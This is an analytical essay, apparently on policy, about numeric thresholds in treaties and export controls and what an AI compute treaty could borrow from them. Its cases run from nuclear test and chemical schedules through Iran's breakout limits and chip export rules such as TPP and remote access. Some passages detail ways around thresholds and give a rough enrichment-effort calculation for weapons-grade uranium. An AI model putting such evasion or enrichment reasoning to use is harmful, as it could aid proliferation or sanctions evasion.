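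In the Nevada test, CORRTEX put the American explosion at between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the limit. According to the Soviet news agency TASS, distant Soviet seismic stations measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. US officials insisted that the test had complied, and they were probably right, because an error of one metre in the distance to the cable can change the CORRTEX result by about 50 kilotons. After the second explosion, at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, another statement in the Reagan Library (1988) nonetheless claimed that the experiments had demonstrated the method's effectiveness. OTA had concluded that on-site measurement would not be much more accurate than well-calibrated seismic measurement.

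The treaty entered into force in December 1990 with a new verification protocol. FAS records that it provides for on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and for on-site measurement above 50. Foreign observers can therefore be present at tests well below the cap. Both thresholds apply to the planned yield, which the testing party knows and can declare beforehand. The protocol did not specify how much uncertainty is tolerable, and OTA thought no measurement could settle this, because the point at which verification ceases to be adequate is "a political judgment".

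A cap can also encourage states to build up to it, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did with cruisers. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for limits below existing levels, because it required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, the largest warships. But it limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns without limiting how many a navy could have. Most existing cruisers were smaller, but every navy expected its rivals to use the full allowance, and the 10,000-ton "treaty cruiser" soon became the standard design. The competition continued until a further treaty in 1930 limited total cruiser tonnage. The 1922 treaty measured tonnage as "standard displacement", which included ammunition and stores but left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers, and a foreign navy could not easily check the result. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded the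 limit by a tenth or more while their governments declared them compliant.

### Tiers: the chemical schedules

Few of the many numbers in the Chemical Weapons Convention are prohibitions. Whether a stock is a weapon depends on the general purpose criterion, while the tonnages mostly determine which factories have to declare their work and which ones inspectors visit routinely. Rautenbach and Kumar explain in *Chemical Weapons Convention* that the three schedules rank chemicals by the risk they pose and by how much civilian industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents, such as sarin and mustard gas, and close precursors, all of which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, pose a significant risk, but industry doesn't make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, which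 manufacturers use to make plastics and armies used as a poison gas in the First World War.

The Convention's Verification Annex sets the thresholds below, which apply to quantities per year. The member states decided the percentages for mixtures later.

| Chemicals | Declaration required | Routine inspection | Mixtures that need no declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Above 100 g for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals; any amount for protective work | All declared facilities | No percentage set |
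| Schedule 2A: BZ, an incapacitating agent | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg | Up to 1%; up to 10% if the yearly amount is below the inspection threshold |
| Schedule 2A: other toxic chemicals | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne | As for BZ |
| Schedule 2B: precursors, such as thiodiglycol | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes | Up to 30% |
| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | Up to 30% |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | No percentage set; only synthesis counts |
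| Other unscheduled organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | No percentage set; only synthesis counts |

The one actual cap limits each party to a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, which it may hold only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

The Convention doesn't explain how the negotiators chose these figures. They seem to be a compromise between risk and the burden on industry, since a one-kilogram threshold for phosgene would have covered many harmless plants. Trade rules also loosen from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3. A party must announce any export of a Schedule 1 chemical 30 days in advance and may send it only to another party. It can't export Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties either, apart from some dilute mixtures and consumer goods. It can export Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party as long as it obtains a certificate from that country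 stating the end use and ruling out resale.

The counting rules matter as much as the tonnages. For Schedule 2, the thresholds apply to each plant, meaning a production unit within a larger site, and a plant must be declared if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years. A company could run two plants side by side, each using 0.9 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, and declare neither. For unscheduled chemicals, the 200-tonne threshold covers the whole site, so a company cannot avoid declaration by dividing production between buildings.

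The rule for mixtures creates another gap. Suppose a textile factory uses 40 tonnes a year of a printing paste that is 25 per cent thiodiglycol. It handles ten tonnes of the chemical but doesn't have to declare any, because the paste is below the 30 per cent limit. If the paste were 35 per cent thiodiglycol, the factory would handle 14 tonnes, have to declare them and be liable to inspection. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the firm that blended the paste from pure thiodiglycol would still have to declare its own processing, and because the purpose test applies to any quantity at any concentration.

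Declared imports and exports often fail to match, even when governments report honestly. Rautenbach and Kumar, who work for the organisation that implements the Convention, call these discrepancies a long-standing issue. The causes they list include differing approaches to mixtures, confusion over units of weight, and shipments that leave one country in December and reach another in January. Governments also understood "import" and "export" differently until 2008, when the parties agreed that, for reporting purposes, both words meant physical movement across the border, excluding transit. The organisation's staff still have to write to both governments about each mismatch and ask them to check their records.

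#### New routes around a fixed list

A list of named chemicals covers only the production methods its drafters had in mind. In the opinion article *The Sarin shortcut*, Jogalekar (2025) argues that AI tools are making this weakness more serious. Drug chemists already use software that proposes ways to make a molecule, and the same software could suggest a route to a known agent through chemicals that no schedule names. Other programs look for molecules that would have the same effect on the body as a listed agent but belong to a different chemical family. Jogalekar contrasts the speed of these tools with the 27 months between the first use of a Novichok agent and its addition to the schedules. He proposes that regulators judge substances by their biological effects, for instance by flagging any compound whose measured activity exceeds a set level.

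The objection is sound for the schedules, but the drafters partly anticipated it. The rows for unscheduled chemicals cover organic compounds that appear on no list, with a lower threshold for those containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many warfare agents. A government that built a large plant around a new route would probably have to declare it, but a small group would not, because it could do great harm with far less than 30 tonnes. The thresholds suit military production by states. For lone attackers, Jogalekar's main concern, the Convention relies on national criminal law and on suppliers who check their customers. His alternative, a threshold for biological effect, would also have a problem, because someone has to suspect a compound and test it before its activity is known.

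### A detection quantity: eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material at which the agency can't rule out that a state could make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. For uranium below 20 per cent, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Typical reactor fuel contains that much uranium-235 in about two tonnes of uranium.

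These quantities set how large a loss inspectors should be able to detect, not how much a state may own. Japan legally holds tonnes of plutonium, while a state that secretly diverted 7 kilograms would be in violation even though the quantity set for plutonium is 8. Inspectors should detect a loss within about a month for unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium and within a year for low-enriched uranium, because a state could turn the first two into a weapon much sooner.

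The figures date from estimates made in the late 1960s and 1970s, which outside experts recommended to the IAEA. They assumed a country building its first weapon with a fairly simple design, and added an allowance for material lost in processing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so a similar design would leave about 2 kilograms for such losses.

Critics have long argued that a competent state can build a weapon with less than a significant quantity. The US Department of Energy has stated publicly that 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the significant quantity, is enough for one weapon. In the 1990s Paine, who co-wrote the test-ban study, and his colleague Thomas Cochran went further, arguing that the IAEA should reduce its figures by about a factor of eight, but the IAEA kept them. It can reply that a significant quantity is a planning figure for a first weapon and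 was never meant as the minimum an experienced designer would need. Even so, a state that took half a significant quantity might have enough for a bomb without exceeding the loss that inspections are planned to detect.

Lowering the significant quantity for plutonium from 8 kilograms would not by itself make inspections more sensitive. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, may handle 8,000 kilograms a year. If inspectors can measure that flow to within 1 per cent, they are uncertain about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. They already compensate for this uncertainty with cameras, seals and more frequent checks. If the target were one kilogram, they would either need many more of these measures or have to acknowledge that the target could not be met.

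The significant quantities also apply only to material that inspectors know about. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the IAEA's earlier system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, though other governments discovered the programmes, or the states abandoned them, before they produced weapons. Iraq came close despite regular inspections. A more accurate figure for plutonium would not have helped there, because the inspectors were checking the wrong sites. After Iraq, governments gave the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared facilities but left the significant quantities unchanged.

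### A cap derived from breakout time: the Iran agreement of 2015

In the 2015 agreement between Iran and six other powers, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the negotiators started from a period of time and worked back to the limits. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped complying. In 2015 the US government put Iran's at two to three months. It wanted at least a year, which it thought would be long enough for inspectors to notice and for other governments to respond. Three of the limits together determined the result:

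- Iran would not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power reactors, for 15 years.
- It would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, also for 15 years. This amount contains about 203 kilograms of uranium.
- It would enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, the IR-1, for ten years. It had previously installed nearly 20,000.

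A rough calculation shows how these combine. The bomb's worth of material is one significant quantity, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Making 28 kilograms from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU if the centrifuges leave 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste. An IR-1 does about 0.9 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550 and would need about 14 months. If Iran started with its permitted stockpile, which is already partly enriched, the remaining work would fall to about 4,400 SWU, which would take just under a year.

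No single limit would have achieved this. With the same 5,060 centrifuges but about 1,250 kilograms of the gas at 3.67 per cent, Iran could have started entirely from enriched material and finished in about four months. With the permitted stockpile but four times as many centrifuges, it would have taken less than three months. The cap on enrichment had to be low because most of the work comes early. A plant has done roughly three-quarters of the work needed for weapons grade by the time uranium reaches 3.67 per cent, and about nine-tenths by 20 per cent. The type of centrifuge mattered as much as the number, since newer models do several times the work of an IR-1. A limit on the number alone would have encouraged Iran to replace old centrifuges with better ones.

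The one-year estimate rested on weak assumptions. It used one significant quantity as the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, but if half that amount is enough, breakout takes about half as long. It also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, which inspectors monitored, when it might have preferred a secret one. The estimate left out the months needed to turn the uranium into a working weapon, so in that respect it exaggerated the danger. The one-year breakout time was also temporary, because Iran could have added centrifuges after the tenth year, which would have shortened it again.

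The agreement is now defunct. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019 and was enriching to 60 per cent by April 2021. When Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium at that level, according to the IAEA. About 42 kilograms of such uranium contains one significant quantity, so the stockpile was enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Britain, France and Germany then started the procedure for restoring United Nations sanctions, which returned in September 2025. Iran, Russia and China rejected the procedure as invalid, and in October Iran declared that it no longer considered itself bound by any of the agreement's restrictions.

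### Disputes that the numbers left open

Iran's first breach is the best evidence that numeric caps pre-empt disputes. On 1 July 2019 IAEA inspectors found 205 kilograms of uranium in a stockpile limited to about 203. The excess was tiny, but Iran had announced it and nobody questioned the measurement. The dispute was over whether Iran was entitled to exceed the limit. Iran cited a clause under which it would treat renewed US sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments "in whole or in part", but European governments still urged it to return to the limit.

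The same agreement was less clear about heavy water, which some reactors use. Iran had to export any heavy water beyond its own needs, which "are estimated to be" 130 tonnes in the text. Inspectors found 130.9 tonnes in February 2016 and 130.1 that November. They could weigh the heavy water precisely, but the agreement didn't specify whether the estimate was also a limit. Iran ended the matter by shipping some of the surplus abroad.

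Negotiators can also leave a threshold to be set later. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, exempted mixtures with a "low concentration" of certain chemicals from declaration and left it to the member states to decide what "low" meant. They agreed on 30 per cent for Schedule 3 and the Schedule 2 precursors in 2000, but did not settle the rule for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 until 2009. In the meantime, each government could apply its own percentage, so the same mixture might be declarable in one country and exempt in another.

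An openly inaccurate counting rule sometimes prevents disputes better than an accurate one. The 1991 START treaty, which Scher and colleagues also cite as a precedent, limited each side to 6,000 warheads but counted a bomber that carried only gravity bombs and short-range missiles as a single warhead, however many it could carry. Both governments knew the true number was higher, but inspectors could count aircraft much more easily than bombs in a guarded store, and the two sides didn't have to argue about what a given bomber would carry in a war.

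These cases support a narrower form of the claim by Scher and colleagues. A number can end arguments over meaning if the parties have agreed on what to count and both can check the result. Under the test ban, the United States relied until 1988 on distant instruments and a formula that it had calibrated on the wrong kind of rock. Outside estimates of training compute are similarly indirect, and could easily be wrong by enough to place a run on the wrong side of a threshold. The MIRI draft agreement would avoid this by requiring each party to report large runs under its jurisdiction in advance and by placing inspectors at the training facility. A FLOP limit would then be more like Iran's stockpile limit. If the parties agreed to the number but refused the inspectors, they could expect a dispute like the one that followed the test ban.

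## Limits on computer performance in export controls

Governments have set numeric limits on computers since the Cold War, mostly through export controls, which require a company to get a licence from its own government before selling certain goods abroad. A performance threshold determines which computers need a licence. Such limits require neither inspectors in the buyer's country nor the buyer's consent. Over about forty years, officials have had to replace the unit of measurement several times, usually because engineers had changed how computers worked.

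### From bits per second to MTOPS

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed through a committee called CoCom on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. CoCom rated computers by "processing data rate", roughly the number of bits an instruction handles divided by the time it takes. In 1984 the members raised the ceiling to 48 million bits per second, 50% more than before. According to a press report from that year, *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*, some of IBM's 4300 machines would probably fall under the new ceiling, while Digital Equipment's VAX 11/782 could stay on the banned list. The US government also stopped requiring licenses for computers, including the Apple II, that were rated below two million bits per second and had small memories (Lachica, 1985, *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S*).

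The US Defense and Commerce Departments agreed on the figure of 48 but soon disagreed about what followed from exceeding it. The Defense Department called it a "red line" above which sales of mainframes were effectively banned. Commerce Department officials quoted in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, a 1985 report, insisted that CoCom had explicitly rejected a red line and that the figure only prompted closer scrutiny.

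The processing data rate was also hard to apply consistently. Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, a paper from the US standards institute, lists features of newer computers that caused the difficulty. One is pipelining, in which a processor begins an instruction before finishing the previous one, so timing a single instruction understates how much work the processor gets through. Attached coprocessors and machines that run several instruction streams at once raised similar problems.

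In 1991 CoCom switched to composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The calculation starts with the number of operations a processor can perform per second and adjusts it for the length of the numbers it works on:

> score = operations per second × (1/3 + number length in bits / 96)

A processor that performs 300 million operations per second on 32-bit numbers scores 300 × (1/3 + 1/3), or 200 MTOPS. The score for a machine with several processors is the sum of their scores, usually reduced. The result is a theoretical maximum. *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, points out that the score doesn't measure how well a machine performs on a given task.

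The new unit solved the problem of pipelining, but fixed thresholds still became outdated as computers improved. In the early 1990s the United States required a licence to export computers above 12.5 MTOPS, about the performance of an ordinary computer with an Intel 486 chip. By the summer of 1993, according to Washington Monthly, manufacturers were preparing to mass-produce computers of up to 200 MTOPS, 16 times the threshold. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called static thresholds for supercomputers obsolete.

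### A threshold between availability and need

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study, gives a test for whether any threshold could work. The threshold has to lie above the performance of machines that foreign buyers can obtain regardless of controls, and below the performance needed for sensitive uses such as simulating nuclear weapons or designing stealthy aircraft. The machines that buyers can obtain include small, cheap computers that dealers sell by the thousand, because no licensing office can track them all. If the performance of obtainable machines exceeds what the sensitive uses need, no threshold can work.

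In 1995 some sensitive uses still required computers above the limit of control. According to GAO, the study put that limit at 7,000 MTOPS and found sensitive uses at about 7,000 and from 10,000 upwards. A threshold between 7,000 and 10,000 could therefore protect the upper group of uses but not the lower one. Bill Clinton's administration relied heavily on the study when it revised the controls. From January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers by how much they concerned the US government. Sales to Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, needed no licences, while sales to Iran, Iraq and Libya, in tier 4, were practically forbidden. Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, had two thresholds: 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones.

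GAO doubted the evidence, writing in *Export Controls*, a summary of its criticisms, that the Stanford study had two significant limitations. It also wrote that exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese customer was civilian or military. In congressional testimony, also published as *Export Controls*, GAO added that tier 3 countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that US manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in those countries. This is a fair objection to the claim that foreign rivals would make the sales if US companies could not. It is weaker against the claim that US machines below 7,000 MTOPS were too common to track, since those could reach a buyer without any foreign manufacturer.

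*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), a second Stanford study, applied the test again. It concluded that controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". It found plenty of military applications, but few that were at once extremely important, within the ability of a country of concern to pursue, and dependent on a level of performance that governments could still control.

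#### Clusters of ordinary machines

By 2000, buyers could avoid the threshold by connecting many cheap computers, each far enough below it to need no licence. In August 2000 the United States raised the tier 3 threshold to 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers, but engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) includes photographs of one at Clemson University in South Carolina and another at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. GAO judged the whole system ineffective, and analysts at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

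A 70,000-MTOPS cluster could not replace a 70,000-MTOPS supercomputer for every purpose. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Some calculations also slow down badly when processors have to wait for data from one another. But raising the threshold to 70,000 MTOPS would not have helped, because the next cluster could have more machines.

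GAO recommended a panel of experts, and government and industry representatives later met to replace composite theoretical performance, according to a GAO follow-up note. Meanwhile, the threshold rose again in January 2002, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the official justification for the increase dealt mainly with how easily buyers could get such computers.

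The United States adopted the next unit, adjusted peak performance, in 2006 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary group of exporting states that succeeded CoCom. The unit is expressed in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. It counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, because scientific simulations use such numbers. The formula multiplies peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for other processors. Vector processors therefore reached the first limit of 0.75 WT at a peak of about 0.83 trillion FLOP/s, and other processors at 2.5 trillion.

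| Announced | Unit | Threshold | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Processing data rate | 48 million bits/s | CoCom sales to the Soviet bloc |
| Early 1990s | MTOPS | 12.5 | US exports requiring a licence |
| 1995, in force January 1996 | MTOPS | 2,000 military; 7,000 civilian | US exports to tier 3 |
| July 1999 | MTOPS | 6,500 military; 12,300 civilian | US exports to tier 3 |
| February 2000 | MTOPS | 12,500 military; 20,000 civilian | US exports to tier 3 |
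| August 2000 | MTOPS | 28,000 | US exports to tier 3 |
| January 2001 | MTOPS | 85,000 | US exports to tier 3 |
| January 2002 | MTOPS | 190,000 | US exports to tier 3 |
| 2006 | WT | 0.75 | US exports to tier 3 |
| By 2023 | WT | 70 | Wassenaar control list |

The civilian threshold for tier 3 rose 27-fold in the six years to 2002. MTOPS don't convert to WT at a fixed rate, so readers can't tell from the drop from 190,000 MTOPS to 0.75 WT whether the rule became stricter. The new unit also didn't solve the clustering problem, because a buyer could still assemble a large system from separate purchases below the limit.

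### A unit for AI chips

Adjusted peak performance, the Wassenaar measure, is poorly suited to AI because it leaves out calculations with 16-bit or shorter numbers, which training mostly uses. An H100 performs at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so a computer with one of these chips scores about 60 WT, below the limit of 70. The same chip is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits.

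In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, set its own limits for AI chips going to China. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement hadn't agreed to these limits and were very unlikely to, since they decide by consensus and Russia is a member. BIS could act alone because nearly all advanced chips, wherever they are made, depend on US technology, and US law claims control over them for that reason.

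The measure is now called total processing performance, or TPP:

> TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × number length in bits

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × the number of steps it performs per second, in trillions × the bit length of the numbers it processes. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition in each step. An H100 performs about 495 trillion steps per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is about 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840. At 8 bits it is twice as fast and each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same, and a manufacturer can't lower it by quoting the speed at a different precision.

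#### Chips built to fit the rules

The 2022 rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 and had connections to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. It included connection speed because a chip that exchanges data slowly is less useful in a large cluster. Since the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, NVIDIA needed to change only one. It slowed the connections of its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes per second, left their calculating speed unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

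The slower connections mattered less than BIS presumably hoped. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model (2024) on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software that worked around the slower connections.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this route by replacing connection speed with performance density as a parameter (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the silicon that does the calculating, counting only silicon made with a sufficiently modern process. Under the strictest category, a chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92 (see also Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*,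 2025).

The density threshold makes it harder for a manufacturer to avoid the rule by cutting a powerful chip into pieces. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,960, below 4,800, but it would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19.5 and it would need a licence. A tenth of an H100, with a TPP of 1,584, would escape the rule, but wiring and packaging so many small chips would add cost and slow the system down.

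BIS also created what Mondaq calls a "gray zone" of weaker chips that sellers had to report in advance. It covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, which put it just outside the zone.

| NVIDIA chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
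|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | 19.5 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | 19.5 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No |

NVIDIA had given the H20 faster memory than the H100, but TPP doesn't measure memory speed. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 was better at that work than expected from its TPP score. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 after all, and a few months later the government agreed to grant licences.

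In January 2026 the government relaxed its policy further without changing the thresholds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to export certain chips to China. BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, qualifies. Its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit, so it still needs a licence, but the seller now has a reasonable chance of getting one.

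### Rented computing power

A company can train a model on chips it doesn't own. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal between Nscale, a British data-centre company, and a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, far too high for ByteDance to import it freely, but these chips stayed in Norway.

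BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. In May 2025 it described model training in rented data centres for Chinese companies as a "red flag" for possible military use, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes, but it set no numeric threshold. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, sets one. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", summed across all the relevant chips. These are companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and companies based elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of these countries.

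The threshold of 12 million is equivalent to about 758 H100s, which score 15,840 each. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses a similar figure. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, these chips would take almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's cluster of H800s would have scored about 32 million, and 2,000 B200s score about 72 million. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, would have allowed small orders of more than twice the threshold without a licence. The government never enforced the rule and has now repealed it, along with its control on model weights.

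The counting rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share work over a network as if they were one. Without this provision, a customer could rent 11 million TPP at each of ten sites and connect them for a single training run. The customer could still run finished models for the public at ten unconnected sites, since each site can process users' requests separately. The rule is therefore better suited to limiting large training runs than total computing power.

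A data centre can also cross the threshold without buying anything, by starting to rent chips it already has to a Chinese company. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer that needs its approval, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Training a model for another company can count too, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

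BIS has no inspectors in most of these buildings, so it relies on suppliers to question data centres about their customers. If a data centre won't answer, that is a red flag the supplier must resolve before shipping. The rule requires a licence for any number of advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion high, unless the recipient is a US company or has a US parent. Suppliers that use this exception must report each chip's TPP and the quantity every month, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

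Companies could get around the rule in several ways. Data centres that only run "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose the next video on a social network, need no licence if the supplier reports the arrangement. The same chips can also train a general-purpose model, and their total TPP is the same in both cases, so BIS would have to find out what software the customer runs. ChinaTalk regards the exemption as one of the main ways the rule could fail, and notes that a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance, provides 69 per cent of the revenue of DayOne, which runs two large data centres in Malaysia. As written, the rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent computing power there.

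The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over rented computing, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without that bill.

How much the rule will slow Chinese developers depends on enforcement and on uncertain figures. ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign data centres supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models. In April it estimated the total share at more than a third. In its model, every ten percentage points of rented capacity that the rule stops would delay China's growth in computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The model covers only chips, so it doesn't estimate how far the AI models trained on them would fall behind.

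### What a treaty could borrow

As the history of clusters shows, parties could get around a limit on individual chips by combining permitted ones. A treaty on training therefore has to add up either the chips in a cluster, as some draft treaties do, or the FLOP in a training run. AI developers would probably plan runs just below a FLOP limit, much as navies built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit and NVIDIA designed the H20 to stay within export limits. A second measure can make this harder, as performance density did, but it has to measure something the developer can't easily change.

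The Stanford test applies only partly to treaties. A treaty threshold must still be below what the dangerous activity needs. But the other half of the test assumes that a government is trying to keep machines out of foreign hands, whereas a treaty could restrict what parties do with chips they already own. Widely available hardware would then mainly make verification harder, since a government can't easily monitor a training run on machines that fit in an ordinary office.

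Export controls offer much less guidance on how to agree on a number. US presidents changed the computer thresholds five times between 1993 and August 2000 without asking China or Russia, and BIS rewrote the chip limits a year after introducing them. Treaty parties would have to negotiate each change and accept limits on their own developers, which the United States has never done through these rules. GAO said the computer controls were meant to balance export sales against a military advantage over potential adversaries, and a country subject to the controls has no reason to help preserve that advantage. China had not agreed to the chip limits, so Chinese companies that bought H800s did not violate any Chinese commitment.

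Commercial pressure would also work differently under a treaty. Under export controls, manufacturers lose sales when a threshold is low, so they lobby their own government to raise it. Under a treaty, AI developers on both sides might want a higher limit, but each government would have to weigh its own companies' demands against the benefit to its rival's companies.

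## Defining and counting training compute

Anyone subject to a limit on training compute has to calculate the FLOP in a training run, either from the model's design or from the use of the chips, whereas export officials can look up a chip's speed on its data sheet. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the EU's AI Act, give a formula for each method and let developers choose between them.

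### Counting from the model's design

For large language models, the formula based on design is:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the program calculates the model's prediction (the forward pass), which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then calculates how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass), which takes about twice as many operations. The two passes together take about six operations per parameter per token. A developer that trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

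The formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the parameters in use and 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for all of them. Only the smaller figure reflects the computation the chips performed. It is also consistent with the estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues cite for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further. A treaty that copied the formula without restricting it to dense models would overstate V3's training compute 18-fold.

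The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with others in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. The European Commission treats this work as negligible if the model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. That condition, which every large model meets, looks like a mistake. *Scaling laws for neural language models* by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission cites for the formula, instead compares passage length with the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. A 70-billion-parameter model might have a width of about 8,000. Passages of 8,000 tokens would then add about 8 per cent to the total, while passages of 130,000 tokens would more than double the work per token. The error is usually small because developers use very long passages for only a small part of training,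 but the guidelines don't require this.

### Counting from the chips

The second method uses records of the hardware:

> training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

At a utilisation of 40 per cent of the peak speed, 5,000 H100s would complete the 70-billion-parameter run in about 37 days.

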